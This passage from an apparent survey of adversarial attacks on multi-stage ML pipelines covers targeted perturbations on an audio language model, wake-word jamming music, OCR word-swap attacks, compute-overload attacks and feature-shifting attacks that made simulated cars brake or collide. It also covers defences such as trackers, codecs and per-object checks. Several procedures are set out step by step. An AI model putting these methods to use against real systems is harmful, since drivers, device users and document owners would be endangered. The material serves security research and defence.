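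Ziv and colleagues' attack on Qwen2-Audio also used an audio target, a synthesised spoken command. They applied one perturbation to every recording and crafted it using only the model's encoder, not its language model. On three collections of speech, the model's transcript matched "unlock the door" exactly for 93% of recordings on average, and "I will delete your data" for 92%. Random noise with the same budget of 0.02 never produced a target phrase. This is strong control over a generating model, but they tested only one.

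### A picture as the target

Many image encoders have no text space, so an attacker can't aim at a description. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, aim at an example picture instead, which they call the threat image. They train a network G to produce a separate perturbation for each input by minimising

$$2\,\big\|f(x+G(x)) - f(x_t)\big\|_2 + \|G(x)\|_2$$

Here $x_t$ is the threat image. The first term brings the features of the perturbed input close to those of the threat image, and the second keeps the perturbation small. The attack succeeds if an unknown classifier gives the perturbed input the same label as the threat image.

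The attacker needs no label or wording, but has less control over the result, which depends on the downstream model's output for the threat image. In one test, the threat image was a picture of a spider, and the downstream classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, which has no spider class. The classifier gave 98% of the perturbed images the same label it gave the spider picture.

Lei and colleagues tested ten encoders trained on labelled or unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. They varied the downstream task and the images used to train G, and the average attack success rate ranged from 61% to 100%. It was lowest when G was trained on CIFAR-10 and the downstream task was to classify larger animal photographs. Using the same perturbation for every image was much less effective, with average success rates between 9% and 76% depending on the task, while a separate perturbation for each image averaged almost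 100% in the same comparison. Fine-tuning the encoders offered little protection, as five of the six fine-tuned encoders still had average rates above 99% and the other had 84%.

Attacks transferred erratically to encoders the attacker did not have. Perturbations crafted on one encoder, SupCon, succeeded 99% of the time on another, NNCLR, while those crafted on SwAV succeeded 4% of the time on VIbCReg. All the classifiers had only ten classes, an easier test for an attacker than the 1,000 in GapAttack.

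Lei and colleagues tested their attack on classification and retrieval, but not on captioning or image generation. The attack targets the embedding of a real picture, so a successful perturbation places the image's embedding among those of other pictures without correcting for the modality gap. If the embedding's position limits attacks on generative models, this attack should steer them well.

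## Errors that one stage hands to the next

A later model can work correctly and still produce the wrong result if an earlier stage gives it the wrong input. If an attack makes a speech recogniser write "unlock the door", the program that carries out commands is working correctly when it unlocks the door. The attacker only has to fool the upstream model to cause a relayed effect like this.

### Gates that stay shut

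A voice assistant constantly runs a small wake-word detector on the device, and sends speech to a large recogniser in the cloud only after the detector detects a word such as "Alexa". In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) attacked the detector because it has to fit on a small device and Amazon seldom updated it, whereas the cloud recogniser was retrained often. They had also tried earlier adversarial recordings on Alexa and Siri, and both assistants still transcribed the speech correctly.

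They had no copy of Amazon's detector, so they built a surrogate from published descriptions of its design. They then composed guitar-like music by simulating plucked strings, and adjusted the pitch and volume of the notes to raise the surrogate's loss across many simulated rooms. When they played the music near a real Amazon Echo, the share of spoken wake words it detected fell from 92% to 10%. The F1 score, which combines that share with the share of activations that are correct, fell from 92.5% to 11.0%. (The reported precision of 11% would mean about eight false activations for every correct one, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' remark that false activations were uncommon.)

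The loudness of the music doesn't explain the result. The Echo responded to 14 of 90 wake words when the adversarial music played from 7.7 feet away at 70 decibels, the same level as the spoken command. It responded to 264 of 270 in total when random notes, random music or real guitar music played at the same volume and distance. Adversarial music at 40 decibels still blocked at least half of the wake words, although the researchers ran the controls only at 70. Adversarial music that started one second after the wake word had no effect.

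This attack did nothing to the speech recogniser. Suppose a gate passes a share p of genuine events, and a later model correctly handles a share q of those it receives. The system as a whole then handles

$$p \times q$$

With p = 0.10, even a perfect recogniser can respond to only 10% of commands. The same limit applies to every model after the gate, and p doesn't depend on any of them. An attack that silences the gate therefore disables all the later models without having to transfer to them. The only transfer in this experiment was between two detectors, from a surrogate to Amazon's. A test that reports only the final success rate doesn't show this, because it combines inputs lost at the gate with the later models' own mistakes.

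Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019), in *AudiDoS*, dealt with the timing problem by playing one perturbation continuously, whatever the user says and whenever they say it. During training they shifted it by random amounts so that it would not need to line up with the speech. The attacker had a copy of the target, a network that recognises single spoken words. When the perturbation was played through the air, the network's error rate was 78%, against 48% for random noise of the same magnitude. Without the noise comparison, the attack would have looked much more effective than it was.

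### Gates that open too often

The opposite error starts a later model that should have stayed idle. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) describes FakeWake, a study that searched automatically for words that sound like a wake word and activate voice assistants by mistake. An attacker could use such a word to activate an assistant without the user noticing and then issue a command, although these words are not perturbed recordings.

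Every extra input takes computing time, even when the model that receives it handles it correctly. Li and colleagues designed AESOP to exploit this by making a pipeline do as much computation as possible. The computation in each stage is the amount needed per item multiplied by the number of items that reach it, and upstream outputs determine that number. In one version of their traffic pipeline, processing a detected car for its number plate takes about 332 billion arithmetic operations, while recognising a person takes 10.4 billion. One falsely detected car therefore adds about as much computation as 32 falsely detected people.

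AESOP first estimates how much an attack could increase the computation on each route through the pipeline. It then perturbs the image so that the detector reports many objects of the type sent down the most vulnerable route. Li and colleagues compared it with three older attacks that targeted only the detector and used no information about later stages. All four could change each pixel by up to 4% of its range. The table shows how many times more computation the attacked images required than clean ones.

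| Pipeline | Overload | Phantom Sponges | SlowTrack | AESOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitoring | 103 | 13 | 61 | 329 |
| Wildlife conservation | 22 | 0.96 | 9.3 | 2,028 |
| Smart home | 7.5 | 0.73 | 7.3 | 870 |
| Expressway surveillance | 110 | 1.4 | 117 | 2,408 |
| Missing-child alerts | 112 | 23 | 96 | 622 |

The older attacks are the better test of harm to unseen models, because AESOP's attacker had access to every model in the pipeline. Two of the older attacks increased the computation in every pipeline at least sevenfold, but Phantom Sponges slightly reduced it in two pipelines. In the wildlife pipeline, only animals that the detector labels as elephants go on to the classifier that uses the most computation, so extra detections with other labels add little work. An attacker who doesn't know the routing may therefore send many extra detections to a branch that uses little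 computation.

The five pipelines used untrained or partly trained models, so these multiples show how much extra work the designs allow, but not how easily an attacker could cause it in a working system. Li and colleagues also crafted perturbations on a surrogate detector and tested them on two others, where the work still rose by a factor of 3.6 to 58.

They then built a version of the traffic pipeline from fully trained models. The detector sent the plate reader six items from ten clean images and 9,315 from ten attacked images. Throughput fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second. In a separate test, a single attacked image among 100 cut throughput from 0.66 to 0.32.

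Production systems often limit the queue between two stages and discard whatever doesn't fit. With such a limit and batch processing, throughput recovered to 0.354 images per second, but the queue discarded 9,011 of the 9,315 detections, or 96.7%. It discarded none on clean images. The queue doesn't distinguish false cars from real ones, so in mixed traffic it would probably discard many real ones too. A flood of false detections can therefore keep real events from reaching the later model, just as a closed gate does.

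### Wrong words

When a text recogniser passes its output to a language model, any harm has to come through misread words. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, measured this harm with Tesseract, a widely used open-source text recogniser, and classifiers that judged whether a film review was positive. Their attack worked backwards from the classifier:

1. For each word in the review, list the words within two letter changes of it, and find the replacement that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct answer.
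2. Apply the most damaging replacements until the classifier's answer is wrong.
3. Perturb the image of each affected line until Tesseract reads the new words.

In one review, Tesseract read "best" as "mess" and "fun" as "junk", though a person would still see the original words. The classifier's score for a positive review fell from 0.91 to 0.07. The researchers attacked 250 correctly classified reviews from each of two collections. Accuracy fell to 5% on one collection and 0% on the other. In another test, which used news documents on four topics, the classifier assigned 86.3% of the resulting texts to the topic the attacker had chosen.

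The attacker used the classifiers to choose the words, so they were not unseen models. But Song and Shmatikov also made Tesseract read words as their opposites, which requires no knowledge of any later model. In most of the 16 fonts they tried, this worked for more than 90% of 120 words. They also perturbed an image of an email so that Tesseract read a promise to "increase" troop numbers as a promise to "decrease" them. A later model would draw the wrong conclusion from this text even if it interpreted the text perfectly, although they did not run one on it.

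Damage is easier to repair when the attacker has not aimed it at a particular meaning. In *AIRRI*, Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop students from photographing assignments and having a chatbot complete them. They rendered nine university assignments with stripes, wider spacing and letters of uneven darkness, ran three text recognisers on the images, and gave the output to ChatGPT. The distortions did not depend on ChatGPT. ChatGPT's error rate, averaged over the three recognisers, rose from 7.4% to 55.6%, but individual results varied widely.

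| Text recogniser | Word errors, clean | Word errors, distorted | ChatGPT errors, clean | ChatGPT errors, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 24.9% | 96.7% | 5.6% | 22.2% |
| GOT-OCR2 | 63.3% | 61.9% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| Tesseract | 10.7% | 100% | 5.6% | 100% |

EasyOCR got almost every word wrong, yet ChatGPT still completed most of the assignments. A word with one wrong letter counts as a full error, but a language model can often guess the intended word. GOT-OCR2 made far fewer word errors on the distorted pages, but its output led to twice as many ChatGPT errors. That gap is only four marks out of 18 (nine assignments, each marked out of two), so the order of the two recognisers could easily be due to chance. The distortions were also plainly visible. Salaun and colleagues tried optimised perturbations on the text recognisers too, but did not pass those results to ChatGPT.

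Word error rate is a poor guide to downstream harm, except when recognition fails completely. Misreading "increase" as "incraese" or as "decrease" counts as one word error in either case. A language model can correct the misspelling, but it can detect the wrong word only if the surrounding text contradicts it. The same should apply to speech transcripts.

### Wrong boxes and clips

Many models that extract information from forms and receipts use the position of each word as well as its spelling, since a number beside "Total" means something different from the same number beside "Date". In *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen Tien and Le (2025) shifted the boxes that a text recogniser draws around words and lines, within limits that kept the layout plausible. In every model they tested, shifts chosen with gradients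 did more harm than random ones.

In the chain-rule account, this experiment measures how sensitive the later model is to an upstream error. It doesn't show that an attacker could cause that error, because the researchers edited the boxes directly instead of perturbing the page until the text recogniser misplaced them.

An audio detector can make the same kind of mistake with timing. If it starts the clip half a second late, a recording of a breaking window may lack the crash and contain only the tinkle of falling pieces. The event classifier could then give a reasonable label to a misleading clip. None of the audio experiments discussed so far tests this.

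### From a half-metre shift to a needless stop

In a self-driving car, a tracker links detections of the same object across frames, a predictor estimates where the object will go, and a planner decides when to brake or steer. A second survey titled *SoK*, on sensor attacks against autonomous vehicles, sets out conditions for an error to pass along this chain. A false detection generally has to last several frames to mislead the tracker, and longer to mislead the predictor. But prediction can make an error more dangerous. A fake car at medium distance may be too far to cause braking until the predictor extends its apparent motion into the victim's path. These conditions are expert judgements based on 121 papers, not measurements.

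Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, measured such a chain in collaborative perception, in which nearby vehicles exchange features computed from their laser scans and merge them into a shared view of the road. The attacker controls one of these vehicles and has a copy of the perception model, but does not know the victim's tracker, predictor or planner.

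Their attack, PosePert, makes a real car appear slightly away from its true position. In each frame the attacking vehicle goes through these steps:

1. It tracks the surrounding traffic and selects a car close to the victim, usually in the next lane.
2. It uses a stand-in predictor to plan small shifts that would make this car seem about to enter the victim's path.
3. It simulates the laser reflections that the car would produce at the shifted position, and converts them into features.
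4. It amplifies these features, in most tests by a factor of two or three, so that they outweigh the honest features from other vehicles. A small network refines the result before the vehicle transmits it.

The perception part takes about 36 milliseconds, fast enough for live traffic. In single-frame tests with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, the detected box matched the attacker's chosen box closely enough to count as a success in 75% to 94% of cases. The attack also worked when the victim and the attacker used different feature extractors.

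In the driving tests, Zhang and colleagues attacked three frames and allowed a shift of at most 0.5 metres in each. This produced about 1.4 metres of cumulative tracking error and then roughly 3 to 5 metres of prediction error. They measured the 0.5-metre limit from the car's true position, so the 1.4 metres is probably a total over the three frames rather than the final displacement.

Extrapolation explains why the error grows. If the tracker places a car e metres from its true position and gives it a false sideways speed v, a simple prediction T seconds ahead is wrong by about

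$$e + vT$$

A position error of 0.5 metres and a false speed of 1.5 metres per second put the prediction 3.5 metres off after two seconds. Any predictor that extends recent motion will make a similar mistake, so an attacker may not need to know which one the victim uses.

The experiments mostly support this. When the attacker planned with a predictor called GRIP++ and the victim used another, Trajectron++, the median prediction error was 4 to 5 metres, compared with 3 to 5 metres when both used GRIP++. In simulated traffic, the predicted path of the shifted car came within 3 metres of the victim in 38% to 50% of scenes with different predictors, and in 25% to 46% with the same one. But Trajectron++ was also less accurate without an attack, averaging about 2 metres of error against 0.7 for GRIP++, which may partly explain its higher rate. The two cars were also already between 3.4 and 7.7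 metres apart in the simulated scenes. On recordings of real traffic, the rates dropped to 9% with different predictors and 11% with the same one.

Recorded traffic can't react, so Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack in a driving simulator, where the victim's car responded to what it perceived. In 12 runs, they shifted the perceived position of a car in the next lane towards the victim's lane. The victim braked on a clear road in 9 of them, and the attack slowed it by 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. In 10 other runs, they shifted the perceived position of a stopped car out of the victim's lane. The victim braked late or hit the car in 4 of these. They describe two collisions, at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h. Some attacks failed because the tracker smoothed the shift away or the planner kept enough distance.

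This is good evidence that a small error can pass through later stages the attacker doesn't know and change how a vehicle behaves. It is weaker evidence about ordinary adversarial examples, because the attacker altered and amplified the shared features directly, which someone who can only change the light or sound reaching a sensor can't do. The stand-in predictor also helped to choose the shifts. In the driving simulator, the victim used GRIP++, the same predictor the attacker had planned with in the earlier tests, so those runs don't show that the braking and collisions would also occur with a different predictor.

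### Checking one object at a time

Existing defences for collaborative perception mostly missed these half-metre shifts. Some compare each vehicle's whole feature map with the others, but a shifted car affects less than 0.3% of the map, so the average barely changes. Others look for conflicts between the merged view and the space each vehicle sees as empty. A shifted box still overlaps most of the real car, so there is little conflict. Zhang and colleagues tested defences of both kinds in the simulated driving scenes. These defences detected 5% to 13% of attacks, at thresholds that also flagged 5% of clean cases.

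Their own defence, PoseGuard, checks objects individually. It first selects those whose predicted paths come close to the vehicle's planned route, then narrows these to objects whose position in the merged view doesn't match the vehicle's own sensor data. For each remaining object, it compares the features that different vehicles sent for the small area around it, and flags the object if they differ too much.

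At the same false-alarm rate, PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of attacks in the simulated driving scenes and about half in real traffic. It also flagged the attack in all 22 driving-simulator runs. For the detection rates, the researchers tested only the final comparison and assumed that the earlier steps had selected the right object. Those steps matter in practice because, if the system applied the final comparison to a genuine object ten times a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average.

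PoseGuard depends heavily on the amplification. In the single-frame simulated tests, it detected at least 96% of full attacks, but only 9% to 15% of attacks with the simulated reflections at normal strength and no refining network. Those weaker attacks still moved the detected box successfully in 42% to 68% of cases. An attacker who accepts a lower success rate can therefore usually avoid detection.

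## Later stages and processing steps that cancel an attack

A self-driving car can still stop at a stop sign that its detector misses in most camera frames, because the tracker needs only a few detections to register the sign. Engineers add trackers, memories and filters to cope with noise and ordinary mistakes, and these parts also cancel many attacks on earlier stages. Some of them would limit any attacker, but others stop working once an attacker takes them into account.

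### Tracks that survive missed detections

Most trackers in driving systems follow each object with a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's position in the next frame and then corrects the prediction using the new detection. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied a tracker with settings recommended for 30 frames per second. The tracker created a track only after the detector found an object in 6 frames, and deleted it only after 60 frames without a matching detection.

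An attack that merely hides a car from the detector must therefore succeed in 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues conclude that it needs a success rate above 98%, since 59 successes out of 60 would leave the track in place. But even 98% is far from reliable. If the frames are independent, the chance of erasing the track over a given 60 frames is

$$0.98^{60} \approx 0.30$$

An even chance of success requires a 98.9% success rate per frame, and a 90% chance requires 99.8%. At 72%, which earlier researchers had reached in a road test, the chance is about three in a billion.

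Neighbouring frames look alike, so a patch that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next. Long runs of misses are therefore more likely than the formula predicts, because it treats frames as independent. The result also depends heavily on the tracker's settings. If the tracker deletes a track after only 5 missed frames, an attack that succeeds in 98% of frames erases the track 90% of the time.

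In video tests, hiding the target car for fewer than 60 frames still broke the track in up to 25% of cases. This could happen when the camera car changed direction while the target was hidden, so the target reappeared away from its predicted position.

Jia and colleagues then designed an attack on the correction step. A patch on the back of a car makes the detector miss the real box and report a similar one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the same car. The Kalman filter converts the shift into a false sideways speed. When the patch stops working, the track has drifted too far to match the real car. The attack is prolonged by two rules that normally absorb detector errors: the tracker keeps the false track for up to 60 frames and needs 6 detections to start a new one.

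This attack needed two to three frames on average and succeeded almost every time with three. At two of the filter settings, a single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases. The researchers tested the attack on 20 clips that they selected by hand and altered digitally. They used the tracker to choose where to put the false box, so the tracker was not an unseen model. The half-metre shifts in shared laser-scan features grew as they passed through an unknown tracker, which suggests that an attacker may not need the exact tracker, but the attacker in that case could alter the features directly.

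### Stop signs that the car still obeys

Few studies follow an attack all the way to the vehicle's behaviour. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 highly relevant papers. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested five pairings of a published stop-sign attack with an object detector and followed them through to the vehicle's behaviour.

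They printed the altered signs, filmed them from nine distance bands between 45 and 4 metres, and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each band. In a driving simulator, they then discarded detections at random at the rate measured for the car's current distance. A tracker, a planner and a controller handled the rest. The attacks had average success rates of 5% to 71% against the detectors, but none made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. (Ten runs can't exclude a modest risk. If the true violation rate at one speed were 20%, ten runs would still pass without a violation about one time in ten.)

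Braking distance explains most of this. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a rate a needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

metres to stop. At 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 from 30 mph and 20 from 35 mph. The tracker only has to register the sign before the car reaches that point. One attack on the YOLO v3 detector still let it find the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so a car at 30 mph had plenty of detections in time. The attacks generally worked best at long range, where the sign is small and the car doesn't yet need to react.

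The averages also overstate the attacks' effect. The 71% average is for an attack called RP2 on the older YOLO v2 detector, and it weights every distance band equally. YOLO v2 never detected even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. A clean sign scored the same way would have an "attack success rate" of 66%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed how the attacker crafts the patch. They weighted each apparent sign size to match a real approach and ignored distances at which the car could no longer stop. Success at the distances where it could still stop rose from an average of 31% to 69%. The table compares the original attacks with the new versions, excluding speeds at which the car also failed to stop for a sign without a patch.

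| Attack and detector | Detector fooled, original | Violations, original | Detector fooled, new | Violations, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The average violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. The attacker had a copy of the detector and did not need the tracker or planner, only estimates of the braking distance and the range at which the detector first detects a sign. Slow cars were harder to attack because the patch had to keep working until the sign was close and appeared large. The 10% figure required an extra adjustment to the patch.

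The original attacks still caused some violations when Wang, Luo and colleagues tested YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates. Violations occurred in 18% of runs on average, all at the gentler braking rate of 3.4 metres per second squared. Gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from 20 to 36 metres, and at those distances the original patch hid the sign in nearly every frame. The same patch can therefore endanger one car but not another with the same detector.

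A printed T-shirt, an existing attack on pedestrian detection, also caused collisions in simulation, even though its design didn't account for the later stages. Its collision rate was 47%, compared with 82% for the version that took the system into account. The original T-shirt's rate was 7% at 25 mph and 80% at 35 mph.

The simulation discards each detection independently, which probably favours the tracker. On a real road, glare or a poor viewing angle can last for many frames, and the tracker deletes a track after a run of missed detections. Wang, Luo and colleagues also note that they have not shown the same effects on a real driving system.

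### Signs held in a car's memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence from real products in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They used three published methods to craft patches on two public detectors, stuck the patches on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, and tested four recent commercial car models on a rooftop car park. The cars' recognition systems were unseen models, although these systems performed the same task as the public detectors.

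Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer between models.

The researchers suspected that the cars stored signs they had already detected. To test this, they displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker would have deleted the sign within about three seconds.

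This kind of memory changes how to count success. Suppose the car can detect a sign from d metres away, travels at speed v, and needs t seconds of detection to store it. The approach then contains about d/(vt) separate chances to store the sign, and an attacker who wants to hide it must win all of them. If the researchers measure the attack's success rate $f_i$ in each of n equal distance bands, the chance of hiding the sign from the whole system is

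$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

An attacker who wants the car to register a false sign needs to win only once, which happens with probability

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, a hiding attack, which must succeed every time, works 3% of the time, while a false-sign attack, which must succeed only once, works 97% of the time. Memory therefore makes real signs harder to hide but makes it easier to cause a false detection.

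By this measure, the success rate of hiding attacks on the detectors they were made for fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2, from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE, and from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB. When transferred to six other detectors, SIB attacks hid a real sign 12.4% of the time and created a false one 64.2% of the time.

These percentages depend strongly on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The cars stored a sign after one second, the shortest display tested, so Wang, Xie and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% if t is one second but 2% if it is half a second. The formula also treats the chances as independent, which understates the success rate of hiding attacks if a patch tends to succeed at all of them or fail at all of them.

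Memory can't be the whole explanation for the low success rate on real cars. All six attacks on the one car that did not store signs failed, and both successful attacks were on a car that did. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own models probably matter too. The tests were also run at 5 mph, at which a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 mph it would take less than 4 seconds, so an attack would have fewer chances to fail.

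### A crop that moves

Sometimes the attacker has a copy of only the last model, and an earlier stage disrupts the perturbation before it reaches that model. *Keep on Swimming* (Collado and Stangl, 2024) studied this with a pipeline that reads cheques. A text detector finds and crops the amount, and a handwriting recogniser converts the crop into digits. To make the recogniser output a different amount, the attacker crafts the perturbation on the crop from the clean cheque.

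Pasting the perturbation back into the full image can also move the text detector's box. The recogniser then receives a slightly different crop, and the attack fails even though no part of the pipeline was designed to stop it. The table gives averages for 20 cheques. An edit means inserting, deleting or replacing one character, so zero edits is a complete success.

| How the attacker treats the crop | Edits from the target amount, crop only | Edits from the target amount, full cheque | Full success |
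|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that it stays the same | 0.7 | 4.8 | 5% |
| Averages over random crops | 0.85 | 2.25 | 25% |
| Adapts to the actual crop | 0.05 | 1.1 | 80% |

The adaptive attack periodically runs the altered cheque through the text detector and, if the crop has moved, continues with the new crop. It needs the detector's output but not its weights, so the detector is no longer an unseen model. For an attacker without this output, 25% is probably the better estimate. These percentages represent 1, 5 and 16 cheques, which is enough to show that adapting helps but not to measure the effect precisely.

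In the acoustic monitor, a perturbation crafted on the event classifier might also shift where the detector starts the clip, which would change how the classifier divides the sound into frames.

### Resampling and compression

Audio systems often resample, compress or filter a recording before a model receives it. *WaveGuard* (2021) explains why this processing might remove a perturbation. Rounding each sample to a coarser scale can erase changes smaller than the rounding step, and lowering the sampling rate discards part of the signal, including some of the perturbation.

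The first-order account shows how much of this loss the attacker can avoid. Let the matrix P contain the derivatives of the processed signal with respect to the original one, and let g be the later model's gradient with respect to the processed signal. The gradient with respect to the original signal is then $P^{\mathsf T}g$. The increase in the later model's loss is about

$$\varepsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,(P^{\mathsf T}g)_i \quad \text{if the attacker ignores the processing,}$$

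$$\varepsilon\sum_i \big|(P^{\mathsf T}g)_i\big| \quad \text{if the attacker allows for it.}$$

Suppose the loss has gradient g = (3, −1, 2, 0.5) with respect to four input values, the attacker can change each value by at most ε = 0.1, and a processing step replaces each pair of neighbouring values with their average. The best attack without processing raises the loss by 0.65, but after averaging it raises the loss by only 0.25, because the changes to the first two values cancel out. An attacker who knows about the averaging can change those two values in the same direction and raise the loss by 0.45. Half of the 0.40 reduction therefore depended on the attacker not knowing about the averaging.

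Experiments on speech show a similar pattern. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) tested rounding, smoothing and downsampling as defences, and found smoothing ineffective once the attacker took it into account. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) found that MP3 compression reduced but did not eliminate the errors from adversarial noise, and that it made recognition worse on recordings with ordinary noise.

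Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, compared ordinary compression with neural codecs, which are networks trained to compress sound. They attacked two speech recognisers with a budget of 0.001 and applied the compression only after the attack. The table gives word error rates for 1,000 recordings.

| Processing before recognition | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
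|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec (neural) | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC (neural) | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi (neural) | 8.9% | 5.2% |

Clean recordings had error rates of 5.3% and 3.9% without compression, and random noise within the same budget barely changed them. The neural codecs removed most of the attack's effect. MP3 and Opus halved the errors on Whisper but harmed wav2vec 2.0 more than the attack did, because their bitrates were very low (8 kilobits per second for MP3 and 4.5 for Opus). A normal music file or call would keep much more of the speech, and probably more of the perturbation.

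A neural codec encodes sound with a series of codebooks, each of which captures what the previous ones left out. Too few codebooks damage the speech and too many preserve the perturbation, so a middle number worked best against an attack that ignored the codec. That advantage largely disappeared when Prescott and colleagues let the attacker obtain useful gradients by replacing each codebook choice with a smooth approximation.

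They also tried a common shortcut, which computes gradients as if the codec left the signal unchanged. This produced a weaker attack and made the codecs look more robust than they were. The finding casts some doubt on an earlier result in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022), where constant-bitrate compression still protected against some attacks designed to account for it and forced others to add much more distortion. Those attacks used the same shortcut, so a better gradient estimate might have made them more effective. Variable-bitrate compression was easy to evade even with the shortcut.

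Compression does not reliably stop an attack built to survive it. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) report that their attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average through Opus at moderate bitrates, while an attack on the waveform hardened in the same way succeeded at most 26% of the time.

A perturbation can also survive processing it was never tuned for. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes perturbations that stop eavesdroppers from transcribing private calls. The researchers crafted them on a local surrogate and tested them on four commercial recognisers. Smoothing the audio, or resampling it at 14, 12 or 10 kilohertz, left the success rate between about 75% and 91%, much the same as without processing. The perturbations also worked 80% of the time after a Zoom call. Playing them through the air weakened them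 on some devices. Against Google Assistant, they worked for all ten recordings at 10 centimetres but for only five at 50 centimetres. These were strong perturbations, and listeners rated the sound quality at 2.9 out of 5, so the results are weaker evidence about quieter ones.

### Denoisers as a new target

Speech denoisers can themselves be attacked, although they seem even better filters because their purpose is to remove unwanted sound. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four denoisers directly, using noise shaped so that the speech would mask it. All four could be made to turn understandable speech into gibberish, although one was harder to attack because its gradients became numerically unstable.

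Fifteen audio researchers transcribed samples from the other three. They understood the attacked recordings reasonably well but almost nothing of the denoisers' output. When asked to tell attacked recordings from clean ones, they were right 59% of the time, not clearly better than guessing.

An attacker can therefore use a denoiser to harm a later recogniser without having a copy of the recogniser. The attacker still needs the right denoiser, because perturbations crafted on one did not transfer to another with a different design. Adding random noise before the denoiser weakened the attack, but only at levels that also reduced normal performance. Schwarzer and colleagues did not test whether a denoiser removes a perturbation aimed at the recogniser behind it, which is the most relevant case for cancellation.

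### Several decisions about one sound

An acoustic monitor can also be protected by classifying several short windows of a sound and combining the labels. Suppose it uses five windows, and fooling the classifier in one doesn't change the attack's chance of success in the others. The table compares a rule that sends an alert if any window gets an alarming label with one that requires at least three such windows.

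| Attack success per window | Real alert hidden, any window | Real alert hidden, majority | False alert caused, any window | False alert caused, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 16% | 83% | 16% |
| 60% | 8% | 68% | 99% | 68% |

The any-window rule behaves like the cars' memory and is just as vulnerable to false alerts. A majority vote treats misses and false alerts alike, but it helps only if the attack fails in most windows. If the attack's success rate per window is above 50%, voting makes it more reliable. Overlapping windows share much of the same sound, so combining them would help less than combining independent windows. A siren may fill dozens of windows, but the sound of breaking glass may fit into one or two, which leaves little to combine.

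### What survives an informed attacker

When a later stage cancels an attack, the failure shows a property of the system only if the attacker could not have avoided it. Braking distance sets one such unavoidable limit, because a patch that hides a stop sign must work before the car reaches its last braking point. A low sampling rate sets another. Resampling audio to 8 kilohertz removes all sound above 4 kilohertz, so any surviving perturbation must share the lower frequencies with the speech. These limits make an attack harder but not impossible, and they change with the settings, as the example of the gently braking car shows.

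The cheque reader was protected mostly because the attacker didn't account for the text detector's crop. The detector didn't remove the perturbation, and the attack's success rate rose from 5% to 80% once the attacker accounted for the crop. Using a middle number of codebooks also helped largely because the attacker ignored the codec. An informed attacker's failure is weak evidence of protection if the gradients were poor, as they were with the codec shortcut and the unstable denoiser.

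An attacker who knows nothing about the later stages faces both kinds of loss, so even accidental protection helps against them. But an attacker needs little information to remove the accidental protection. The stop-sign attacker needed two distances, which anyone could estimate by watching the car and testing a similar detector.

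## Defences and guarantees for chained models

Trackers and filters protect a pipeline incidentally. An engineer might also add a second check as a deliberate defence, so that an attack has to fool both checks. Suppose each check fails on 10% of attacked inputs. If the failures are independent, both checks fail on 1% (10% × 10%). If the checks share weaknesses, they may fail on the same inputs, and the joint failure rate can be as high as 10%, in which case the second check adds no protection.

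For failure rates a and b with correlation ρ, the joint rate is

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

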